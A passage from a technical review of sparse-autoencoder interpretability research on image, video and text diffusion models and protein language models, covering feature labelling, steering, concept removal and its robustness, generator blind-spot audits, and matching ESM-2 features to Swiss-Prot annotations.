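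The researchers could test sensitivity only in down.2.1, the one block whose features had labels. For each feature, they selected the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its label, generated the images, and checked whether the feature was active. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of images from random prompts. It covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40% of them. Sensitivity varied widely between features. A low value could mean that the feature misses cases, that the label is inaccurate, or that SDXL Turbo didn't draw what the prompt described. The last problem doesn't arise with language models, because researchers can feed them text that certainly contains the concept.

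To test whether the labels match the features' effects, the researchers gave the model an empty prompt and turned on one feature in the block with all the others off. The CLIP similarity between the resulting image and the feature's label was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that naturally activate the feature and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o had not seen the images from the empty prompt when it wrote the labels, so this is independent evidence that many of the labels describe what the features do.

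Steering can also target part of a picture, which has no close parallel in text generation. Researchers can set the strength separately for each position, for example by painting a region with a brush and adding tiger stripes only there. Surkov and colleagues strongly suppressed features in proportion to their existing activations and measured the average change in pixels on a scale up to 765. Suppressing up.0.1 features changed pixels by 125 inside the active region and 27 outside it. For down.2.1, the change was 148 inside and 116 outside, which is consistent with that block affecting the whole composition.

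They also built a test called RIEBench, with nearly 300 examples in nine categories of edit. In one example, the model generates "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes" from the same starting noise. A vision model outlines the animal in each image, and the researchers rank features by the difference in their share of the total activation within each outline. They then generate the bunny again, adding the most pig-specific features and subtracting the most bunny-specific ones. A good edit brings the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing as little else as possible.

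SAE features gave a better balance than neurons in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere. SAE features also did better than transferring the whole difference between the two sets of updates, though the researchers call this simple method "highly effective". The SAE's main advantage is that it allows a partial transfer. Transferring more features brings the result closer to that of the simple method, apart from what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

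The edits also provide some evidence that blocks specialise. For edits of colour, material, background and style, the ranking selected features from up.0.1 most often. For the other categories, it selected mostly features from up.0.0. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, although these had strong effects when the researchers tried them by hand, possibly because the two prompts in each pair are so similar that the composition hardly needs to change. The ranking also measures differences in activation, so it is only indirect evidence of the features' effects.

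Using the features on the original SDXL required another adjustment, because that model uses classifier-free guidance. At every step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without + w × (with − without)

Suppose adding a feature shifts the output of one run by δ. If researchers add it in both runs, the shifts cancel in the difference and the prediction changes by only δ. If they add it only in the run with the prompt, the prediction changes by wδ. If they also subtract it in the other run, the change is (2w − 1)δ. With w = 7.5, the value Yeung and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three changes are δ, 7.5δ and 14δ. This calculation assumes the feature has the same effect in both runs, but it agrees with what Surkov and colleagues observed. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it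 in both runs, even at twice the strength, and adding it in one run while subtracting it in the other worked best.

On Flux, steering depended more on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if it is unrelated to what earlier layers have produced. Steering at every step caused visible artefacts, so in their examples they steered only the first five of seven steps.

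### What the first step reveals, and when the image can still change

At the start of generation, the network's best estimate of the finished image is an unrecognisable blur. Tinaz and colleagues found that SAE features taken partway through the network's first pass still indicated roughly where objects would appear. They compared the word embedding of a noun from the prompt with those of the labels of the most active features at each position, and marked the positions where the two were similar enough.

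On 5,000 test prompts, the regions predicted from bottleneck features had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the actual regions. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off. Features from the block after the bottleneck gave better predictions, partly because the bottleneck has a grid of only 8 by 8 positions.

An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If an object fills a quarter of the image, marking the whole image as the object gives an IoU of 0.25. We should also expect the information to exist in some form at the first step, because with this type of sampler the prompt and the starting noise normally determine the whole image. The interventions are stronger evidence that these early features represent the layout.

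In the first experiment, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. Inside that quarter, they added the directions of all features labeled with the object, and they subtracted those directions elsewhere. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a book and a banana, and used a vision model to locate the object in each result. In the second experiment, they added a feature for a cartoon look, beach scenes or paintings at every position and generated images for 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if it increased the CLIP similarity between the image and the feature's labels. The last column shows how much the edits in the second experiment changed the image on average, measured by LPIPS, a distance designed to reflect how different two images look to people.

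| Stage of the intervention | Object in the intended quarter | Style edit successful | Change in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

By chance, an object would be in the intended quarter 25% of the time. The researchers could therefore control the layout early on, but hardly at all from the middle onwards. In one middle-stage attempt to move a book to the top left, the large book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the top left became a second book.

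The success rates for style understate the differences between stages, because any increase in similarity counts as a success, so an edit with a random effect would succeed about half the time. The average increase in similarity was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and edits in the final stage changed only fine textures.

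The stages are not strictly comparable, because the layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one, and the final stage was half as long as the others. But the middle-stage edits distorted the image even at 400, so a stronger edit would probably have damaged the picture rather than moved the object. Tinaz and colleagues think the early stage needed such a high strength because the connections between the U-Net's two halves let information bypass the bottleneck.

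Experiments on SDXL also support this. When Surkov and colleagues began steering at a later step, more of the original picture survived. Features from up.0.1, which affect texture, also took effect at later steps than features from down.2.1. However, Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three of their blocks and found no strong specialisation for it. The two findings are compatible, because a block can carry information about the layout without determining it.

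### Following one feature over many steps

Yeung and colleagues wanted features that span the whole denoising process but also show when something enters the image. They took the bottleneck's update at six of the 50 steps and joined the six vectors for each position into one vector with 7,680 entries. An SAE trained directly on these vectors uses much of its capacity to encode repeated information, because activations change slowly. A linear formula could predict 67% of the variance in activations at one recorded step from the activations at the previous recorded step.

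They therefore train the SAE on what the formula fails to predict. If aᵢ is the activation vector at recorded step i, they keep the first vector and replace each later one with the residual

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the fitted matrix and offset. Suppose that a concept appears at the third recorded step and then fades by a tenth at each further step. Its strength is 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73. If the formula predicts that each value will be 0.9 times the last, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A single feature can now represent the moment when the concept appears. Running the formula forwards recovers the whole course of its development.

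The change worked as intended. In the residual SAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the original vectors. The residual SAE explained more of the variance in the residuals (31% against 18%) but less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% against 58%). An ordinary comparison, based on the activations, would make it look worse even though it is better at the task it was built for.

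To test whether the features show when a change occurs, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench and four possible times for the change. They selected the five features whose activations differed most from those in an unchanged run and read off the transition at which these features have their main effect. With the residual SAE, this method identified the time of the change in 60% of cases. With the ordinary SAE, it was right in 25% of cases, no better than guessing, because it assigned nearly every change to the first transition.

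Separate dictionaries for each step are a stronger baseline. Using all the features, a trained classifier could identify the time of the change with 63% accuracy from the separate dictionaries, but only 45% from the residual SAE. This is partly because each feature in the separate dictionaries belongs to one step, so knowing which features changed reveals the time. With only five features, the difference was too small to be reliable (42% against 40%). The argument for the residual SAE is therefore that researchers can follow a single feature through the process, with little loss of accuracy when they look at only a few features.

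The method also worked on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of a given category. With five features and three possible times, it located a change of category with 62% accuracy, compared with 54% for a dictionary similar to TIDE. Yeung and colleagues tested one layer in each model. They note that the method shows when and where a feature changes, but not what the feature means or what effect it has.

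### Diffusion models that write text

These difficulties may come from diffusion or from images, and diffusion models for text help to separate the two. Such a model starts with a row of masked tokens, predicts them all at once, keeps some of its predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, using six layers of each, dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and text from The Common Pile. For comparison, it also trained similar SAEs on two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

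Most of the procedure needed no change. A language model could label features from their strongest tokens, and a second language model could test the labels on new text, with no maps to interpret and no separate vision models. This suggests that work on image generators needs those extra parts because of the images, not because of diffusion. Diffusion did require choosing which positions to train on and when to steer. Wang and colleagues trained one type of SAE on masked positions and another on visible ones, and they steered by adding a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps.

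Steering Dream often worked better than steering Qwen, especially in late layers. In the last layer tested, the better of Dream's two SAEs scored 0.38 and Qwen's scored −0.02. The score combines the increase in the target concept with a smaller term for fluency. In a middle layer, Qwen did slightly better, with 0.14 against 0.11. Dream's advantage may come partly from repeated steering, which gives a feature many chances to affect the same token.

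Inserting an SAE usually worsens a model's predictions, but when Wang and colleagues replaced activations in the early layers of Dream with reconstructions from only a few features, the model predicted masked tokens better than before. They saw the same pattern in LLaDA, but little or none of it in the ordinary models. Such an SAE would score more than 100% on loss recovered, even though its reconstruction still differs from the original activation. Low prediction loss is therefore less reliable evidence of a faithful reconstruction in Dream and LLaDA.

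Features also persist from step to step in text diffusion models, but how much depends on the order in which the model fills in tokens. With a random order, the active features changed relatively little. When the model started with the tokens it was most confident about, the features changed more in the early steps and then stabilised. Features in image models also settle after the first few steps, but the comparison is imperfect because an image model removes noise from every position at once, while a text model replaces masks with definite tokens.

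### Neurons and missing controls

Diffusion language models such as Dream and LLaDA learn from cross-entropy on the masked tokens, whereas image diffusion models usually learn to predict noise by minimising squared error. The four-context argument for polysemantic neurons depends on cross-entropy, so it does not apply directly to image models like Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their neurons may still have several meanings, because Elhage and colleagues also trained their toy networks on squared error, and those networks stored concepts in superposition.

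SAEs do better than neurons in the comparisons on SDXL Turbo and Flux, but these comparisons can't show that the features reflect something the image model learned. Testing that would require a control SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Surkov and colleagues, Tinaz and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues report no such control, nor one with a random dictionary. The "random" baseline that Surkov and colleagues use for specificity consists of random images. Yeung and colleagues mainly compare trained dictionaries for trained models, and Wang and colleagues mainly compare diffusion models with ordinary language models.

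ITDA comes closest to a control for the SAE's training, since its directions aren't trained. Its scores on Flux suggest that a dictionary can get good labels without learned directions. But its entries are real activations from a trained model, so it can't replace a random network as a control. Shabalin and colleagues mention the results of Heap and colleagues on random language models and acknowledge that their own labelling may pick up simple properties such as colour.

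A random network could produce convincing features here for two reasons. Near the end of generation, the input is almost a finished picture, and random layers might preserve enough of its colours and edges for an SAE to find them. At the first step, the image input is pure noise, but the prompt still enters through attention, and random layers could pass on information about its words, as they do with token embeddings in a language model. A feature might then be active whenever the prompt mentions a kitchen. It would score well on CLIP similarity because the finished images, generated by the trained model, would all show kitchens. It would be less likely to outline an object accurately or to move one to a chosen quarter of the picture, so those tests are better evidence that the features reflect what the model has learned.

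## Editing, removing and auditing concepts in image and video generators

Researchers steered SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion and Flux mainly to learn what the features do. Others care about the picture itself, such as a designer who wants to make a face look slightly older or a company that wants its generator to stop drawing a certain character. Both can select the features for the concept, set their strength, and measure the intended change along with the damage to everything else. Measuring the damage is essential because a generator that can no longer draw anything recognizable would also stop drawing the unwanted character. Auditing, a third use, doesn't change the generator and instead uses features to compare its pictures with real ones.

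### Editing through the prompt

A user editing an image with words can ask for "a slight smile" or "a wide grin", but not for every degree in between. To allow finer adjustments, *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the final output of T5, a text encoder used by Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 300 are active on each token. It receives no activations from the denoising network, so its features describe the prompt, not the process that makes the image, and they work with any generator that uses T5.

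To find the features for laughing, the researchers encode two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". They take each feature's highest activation in each prompt and calculate

ratio = activation with laughing / (activation without laughing + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three features have activations of 5, 4 and 0.1 in the first prompt and 5, 4 and 3 in the second. Their ratios are about 1, 1 and 30, and the method keeps only the third feature. A feature that is absent from the first prompt can get a high ratio even if it is barely active in the second, so a single pair of prompts is a shaky basis for the choice. The researchers therefore combine 100 pairs written by GPT-5 and use the direction that these pairs have most in common.

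They multiply this direction by a chosen strength, add it to one token's feature activations, and decode the result. By editing the tokens "woman" and "man" separately, they made the woman in a picture laugh and the man look old. The strength starts near zero and rises over the denoising steps, because the early steps determine the layout.

SAEdit was evaluated on 432 edits to pictures of people, each applied at several strengths. A vision model judged how much closer each edit brought the picture to the target prompt, and LPIPS measured how much the picture changed overall. SAEdit balanced these two measures better than the competing methods, including Concept Sliders, which trains a separate module for every edit. In a user study with 390 comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall in 70% to 93% of cases, depending on the competitor. Two of the four competitors were improvised versions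 of the editing model Flux Kontext, which has no built-in strength control.

These results show that the directions affect the output, but a direction's label may not describe everything it changes. Adding a beard to a woman also turned her into a man, and making a dog green also made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the SAE can't separate concepts that the generator itself links.

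The results also don't show that the edits required an SAE. Because the decoder is linear, changing the activations by a fixed amount adds a fixed vector to the token's embedding. Simpler methods can also find such a vector, including difference in means, which outperformed SAEs at steering language models. Kamenetsky and colleagues compare SAEdit with directions taken directly from T5, but only in example images, where the T5 edits were too weak or changed other parts of the scene. Some of SAEdit's precision also comes from gradually increasing the edit's strength, which would work with any direction. Without this gradual increase, an edit that made a woman look angry also changed her hair colour and necklace.

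### Labelling text-encoder features by their effects

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, worked in the opposite order. They took features from the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested how each one changes an image. They discarded about 90% of the features, keeping those that were active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in image captions. For each remaining feature, they generated four images with steering and four without, and a vision-language model labelled the differences. The labels included "desert", "elderly" and "blonde hair", as well as the vaguer "creative expression".

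They checked the labels on 100 pairs of prompts and features, using CLIP similarity:

| Image | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus label | 0.228 |

Adding the label to the text improved the match with the steered image by a statistically significant but small 0.012, whereas steering had reduced the match with the original prompt by 0.048. The comparison also lacks a row for the original image with the extended prompt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra word rather than from the steering.

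Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer and attributed this to its three text encoders. They trained one SAE on the combined output of all three, and many of its features had no clear meaning. Kamenetsky and colleagues edited the same generator successfully using only the T5 encoder, so the difficulty may come from how Olson's team trained its SAE or chose its features.

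### Removing a concept from an image generator

To remove a concept, Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, intervene in the denoising network instead of the prompt. They trained one SAE for objects and another for artistic styles, each on a different block of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and on all 50 denoising steps. For every feature and step, they calculate

score = share of activation with the concept − share of activation without it

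where each share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation in pictures of dogs and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.039. Few features score highly, and the method selects about two per object on average.

In most denoising steps, a simple classifier could recognise the object from the selected features alone. But it also did clearly better than guessing when given the same number of randomly chosen features, which weakens this evidence.

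The method then reverses the selected features wherever they are more active than usual:

new activation = γ × average activation on the concept × current activation

With γ = −1, an average of 3 and a current activation of 2, the new activation is −6, whereas ablation would set it to 0. A γ of −1 worked for every style, but Cywiński and Deja had to tune γ separately for each object.

They tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. After the removal of a concept such as dogs, classifiers examine new images and produce three percentages:

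- Unlearning accuracy is how often the classifier fails to find a dog when the prompt asks for one.
- In-domain retention is how often it still recognises other objects.
- Cross-domain retention is how often it still recognises the styles.

For styles, SAeUron scored 96.8%, 98.7% and 98.1%, an average of 97.9%. ESD, which fine-tunes the generator to avoid the concept, was the best of the nine methods without an SAE and averaged 91.2%. For objects, SAeUron came second with 83.7%, behind SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for the concept and scored 94.3%.

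Later designs try to separate objects more cleanly. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labelled data to tie each concept to a single feature. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets several features represent one concept, but uses training to give different concepts different activation patterns.

### Damage that the classifiers miss

If removal is scored only by a classifier that looks for the removed concept, an image with a grey smear in place of a horse counts as a success. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a vision-language model to check images for artefacts. The model detected them in 2% of ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and in 57% of images from SAeUron. The true rate after removal may be higher, because on a smaller set of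 images from SAEmnesia the model detected artefacts in 40%, while a majority of human raters saw them in 91%.

The likely cause is the unnatural size of the intervention. At a typical strength, about half of the activation vectors that SAeUron altered had lengths outside the normal range. Reconstruction error could also cause part of the damage. Cywiński and Deja say they keep the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, but Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron leaves it out. Reconstruction error can't be the whole explanation, because two other methods that only add a direction to the original vector also produced artefacts, in 43% and 61% of images.

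Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only to find the object. At each position where a selected feature is active, they replace the whole activation vector with one from a random position in the same image where those features are inactive. They extend the replaced area by one position in every direction. Without this margin, SAeUron's features removed the object only 49% of the time, so information about an object extends beyond the positions where its features are active.

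The table shows their results for objects, in percent. UCE, another method without an SAE, edits attention weights with a formula. G-SAE is an SAE trained with labelled concepts.

| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 | Not given |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 56.1 | Not given |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | Not given |
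| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron with replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE with replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |

UCE removes objects very reliably, but the classifier then recognises barely a third of the styles, so one number is not enough to judge a method. Replacement reduced artefacts for all three SAEs, although with SAeUron it made little difference for dogs and none for humans. The best SAE method is only one point ahead of SalUn, and without an artefact rate for SalUn we don't know which produces better pictures.

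The argument for an SAE is therefore mostly practical. One SAE covers many concepts, and people can inspect its features before using them. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, SAeUron preserved the remaining concepts better than competing methods.

### Removing a concept from a video generator

Editing a concept in a video also requires keeping the rest of the scene steady from frame to frame. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary SAE is poorly suited to this because it encodes each position separately. Their SAE uses convolutions, so a feature's activation at one position also depends on the surrounding positions. The convolutions cover only one frame at a time, so the training loss penalises sudden changes between frames in the features that describe the general scene.

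The researchers reserve a second group of features for the concepts they want to remove, with a separate set for each concept. During training, the generator's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to positions in the video, indicate where each concept appears. Because the researchers decide in advance what these features should represent, this part of the dictionary can't reveal concepts they hadn't thought of.

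To choose among the reserved features, they compare a feature's average activation on the target, a, with its highest average on the background or any other concept, b:

score = a × ln(a / b)

If a is 2 and b is 0.5, the score is about 2.8. If b is at least as large as a, the score is zero. They also drop features that are active in too few of the target videos.

The selected features then provide a mask for each denoising step. Let p be the network's prediction with the original prompt and q its prediction with a harmless alternative. Outside the mask, the program uses p. Inside it, the program uses

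p − s(p − q)

where s sets the strength. At s = 1 this equals q, and larger values push the result further from the unwanted concept.

The researchers compared EraseSAE with other methods for removing nudity, using 100 test prompts. They measured damage by SSIM, which compares the structure of each video with the version made without any removal. Here, a score of 100 means the two are identical.

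| Method | CogVideoX: nudity rate | CogVideoX: SSIM | HunyuanVideo: nudity rate | HunyuanVideo: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 28.3 | – | 68.1 | – |
| Negative prompt | 27.8 | 47.0 | 57.3 | 47.1 |
| SAFREE | 5.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| T2VUnlearning | 2.9 | 42.4 | 10.9 | 60.7 |
| EraseSAE | 2.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 65.7 |

SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embeddings, and T2VUnlearning fine-tunes the generator. On CogVideoX, EraseSAE removed only slightly more nudity than T2VUnlearning but preserved the videos much better. On HunyuanVideo, it was somewhat better at both.

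In a second test, the researchers removed one of five celebrities at a time. A face-recognition program still identified the removed person in 8% of CogVideoX's videos, compared with 63% before removal. It identified the other four in 59% of their videos, so removing one face had only a small effect on the rest.

The convolutional design helped. With an ordinary linear SAE in the same procedure, the nudity rate on HunyuanVideo was 12.8 and SSIM was 57.0, both slightly worse than with T2VUnlearning. Convolutions alone improved these to 9.1 and 61.4, and the rest of the improvement came from separating scene features from concept features.

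But the features mainly help locate the concept, as in Cassano and colleagues' replacement method. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the selected features instead of using them as a mask, the nudity rate fell only from 68.1 to 51.3. The mask may not need to come from an SAE, since the attention maps used in training already show roughly where a concept is. The main comparisons don't include using those maps directly.

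### Whether removed concepts return

*PEAK* (2026) points out that most SAE methods intervene only while the generator is running and leave its weights unchanged. The generator can still produce a removed concept if someone runs it without the SAE. Even with the SAE running, unusual prompts might still produce it. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron withstood prompts designed to bring a concept back, with little loss of accuracy. When Cassano and colleagues repeated this kind of test for objects, SAeUron became much less effective. Wang and colleagues report that EraseSAE resisted such prompts well, but they were testing their own method.

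Methods that change the weights have a similar problem. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six removal methods, not including SAeUron, on 13 concepts. They first confirmed that each edited model no longer drew the concept when given ordinary prompts, then intervened on its internal activations. Objects and nudity often returned, while most styles and copyrighted concepts did not. Interventions with randomly chosen features had much less effect.

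A model may therefore still be able to produce a concept that is absent from its ordinary outputs. But a concept's return during an intervention does not prove that the edited model had kept it. The interventions used information from the original model, so the researchers may have supplied the concept themselves. Some of the images also contained only typical textures or parts of an object. A concept that did not return might still do so under a different intervention.

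### Auditing what a generator leaves out

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that generators draw too rarely or too often, instead of starting from a chosen concept. The researchers took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train many generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky each generated a new image from every caption.

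The researchers then passed both real and generated images through DINOv2, an image encoder unrelated to the four generators, and decomposed its output with an SAE of 32,000 features. Each direction in this SAE is a weighted average of real activation vectors, which makes the dictionary depend less on the random seed. For each feature, they compared the average activation on generated images, g, with that on real ones, r:

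δ = 1 / (1 + e^(r − g))

δ is 0.5 when the two averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which means the averages differ by more than about 2.2. For example, if r is 3 and g is 0.5, δ is about 0.08. The averages combine how often a feature is active with how strongly, so a low δ could mean that a generator rarely draws a concept or that it draws it less recognisably.

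Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white background of documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four generators had trouble with white document backgrounds, but only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. Values of δ correlated at 0.82 between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, but at only 0.41 and 0.46 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two generators. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger differences, which suggests that some blind spots come from a shortage of training examples.

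This dictionary describes the pictures, not the generator's internal workings. A feature for bird feeders is a direction in DINOv2, and a low δ doesn't show whether Kandinsky or PixArt has a similar direction. The audit also misses concepts that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. Some independent evidence suggests that SAE features of DINOv2 are meaningful. Olson and colleagues searched the encoder's layers for features that almost perfectly matched a broader category of objects, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479, compared with 6 among the same number of random vectors.

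An object detector could also count bird feeders, but only after someone had thought to look for them. The SAE's candidates still need checking. Web captions are often vague, and a generator may omit an object simply because the caption doesn't mention it. Prompting the generator directly for a bird feeder would help rule this out. If it still failed, finding the cause would require experiments on its training data or activations.

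## Features in protein and genome models

Protein language models are transformers that process tokens, so researchers can train an SAE on one much as they would on a text model, without choosing denoising steps. Labelling the features is harder because people can't read the sequences. Anyone can guess a label for a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but few people would know that the amino acids GDSGGP surround part of the active site in digestive enzymes such as trypsin.

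Biologists have recorded what many positions in protein sequences do. Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of the protein database UniProt, lists which amino acids bind a metal, form a bond with another part of the chain, or belong to a known domain (a section of a protein that folds and often functions as a unit). Researchers can therefore compare a feature with these annotations instead of asking a language model whether a label fits.

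Most of this work uses ESM-2, a family of open protein models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. As *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains, training hides about 15% of the residues, and ESM-2 learns to predict them from the rest. It is therefore a generator only in a loose sense. Evo 2, a genome model, predicts the next nucleotide of DNA and can continue a sequence the way a language model continues text.

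### Matching features to annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, using 5 million protein sequences. Each SAE has 10,240 features, 32 times the 320 entries in the model's activation vectors. (The paper once gives 10,420, apparently a typo.) For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations.

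To compare a feature with a concept, they scale its activations so that the highest is 1, count it as active above a threshold, and compare the active residues with the annotated ones. They combine specificity and sensitivity, which they call precision and recall, into the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. This is a problem when the concept is a long domain and the feature responds to a small part of it. Suppose the test proteins contain four copies of a domain, each 100 residues long. A feature is active on ten residues, eight of which lie inside three of the copies.

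- Its specificity is 8/10, or 0.8.
- Counted by residue, its sensitivity is 8/400, or 0.02, and F1 is about 0.04.
- Counted by domain, its sensitivity is 3/4, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.77.

Simon and Zou measure a feature's sensitivity as the share of domains it is active in, not the share of residues. One of their features is active on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else, but covered only 1.1% of their residues. Its F1 is 1 with sensitivity counted by domain and would have been about 0.02 by residue.

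The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the test lenient. A feature that is active on one residue in every domain has a sensitivity of 1, so it needs a specificity of only one third to pass the threshold of 0.5 that Simon and Zou use for a match. For example, three features matched a barrel-shaped domain in TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring feature was specific to these receptors. The other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so the matched concept is too narrow a label for them.

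### Neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou tested 433 concepts and report up to 2,548 matching features per layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons up to 15. Some of the more than four million possible pairs of features and concepts would match by chance, so Simon and Zou selected pairs on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also passed on another 25,000.

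The match counts exaggerate the SAE's advantage. The dictionary has 32 times as many features as there are neurons, and the 46 matching neurons are 14% of the 320. The 2,548 also seems to count feature-concept pairs, so that a feature matching two concepts counts twice, because the paper says elsewhere that Swiss-Prot labels less than 20% of features, which would be fewer than 2,048. The "neurons" are also entries of the residual stream, which makes them a weak baseline. The wider range of concepts is better evidence for the SAE, although a larger dictionary has an advantage there too.

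As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and biases, then trained new SAEs with the same dictionary size on the resulting model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds were closely associated with one type of amino acid. These resemble the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in random language models. Most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on a residue's surroundings, so matching features to them separates trained from random models more clearly than automated scores did for text.

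### Labels, missing annotations and steering

Most features have no Swiss-Prot label, so Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each one, Claude saw about 40 proteins with their database entries, the strength of the activation and the residues where it occurred. It then used its description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One description identified a spiral structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation.

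In this test, Claude didn't have to predict which residues would activate the feature. It also had the database entries of the new proteins, including their names, families and known functions, so the result may not extend to proteins that nobody has studied.

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature is active on a single residue of the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation, and InterPro, another database, lists the motif for the remaining protein. Another feature pointed to a missing annotation for a protein-cutting domain, which InterPro also confirmed. A third suggested sites where bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say these sites need further validation.

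Researchers steered ESM-2 using three features that are active on every third residue in collagen-like proteins, where glycine repeats at that interval. They gave the model a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden residue. Raising the features' activations only on that glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine regardless of the repeat affected only the position where the researchers changed them. In a longer sequence, the effect of the three features continued through several repeats and faded around the fifth hidden position.

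The shift in predictions is good evidence that ESM-2 uses these features to continue the pattern, because the researchers changed nothing at the positions where the shift occurred. But they tested only a few short sequences, and glycine repeats are far simpler than an active site or a binding pocket.

### Larger models and predicted structures

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same test to ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained a Matryoshka SAE and a TopK SAE on each model. Every SAE had 20,480 features, about 100 of which were active per residue. The table shows how many concepts had a feature with an F1 above 0.5, and lists the four largest categories separately.

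| Concepts | Number tested | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

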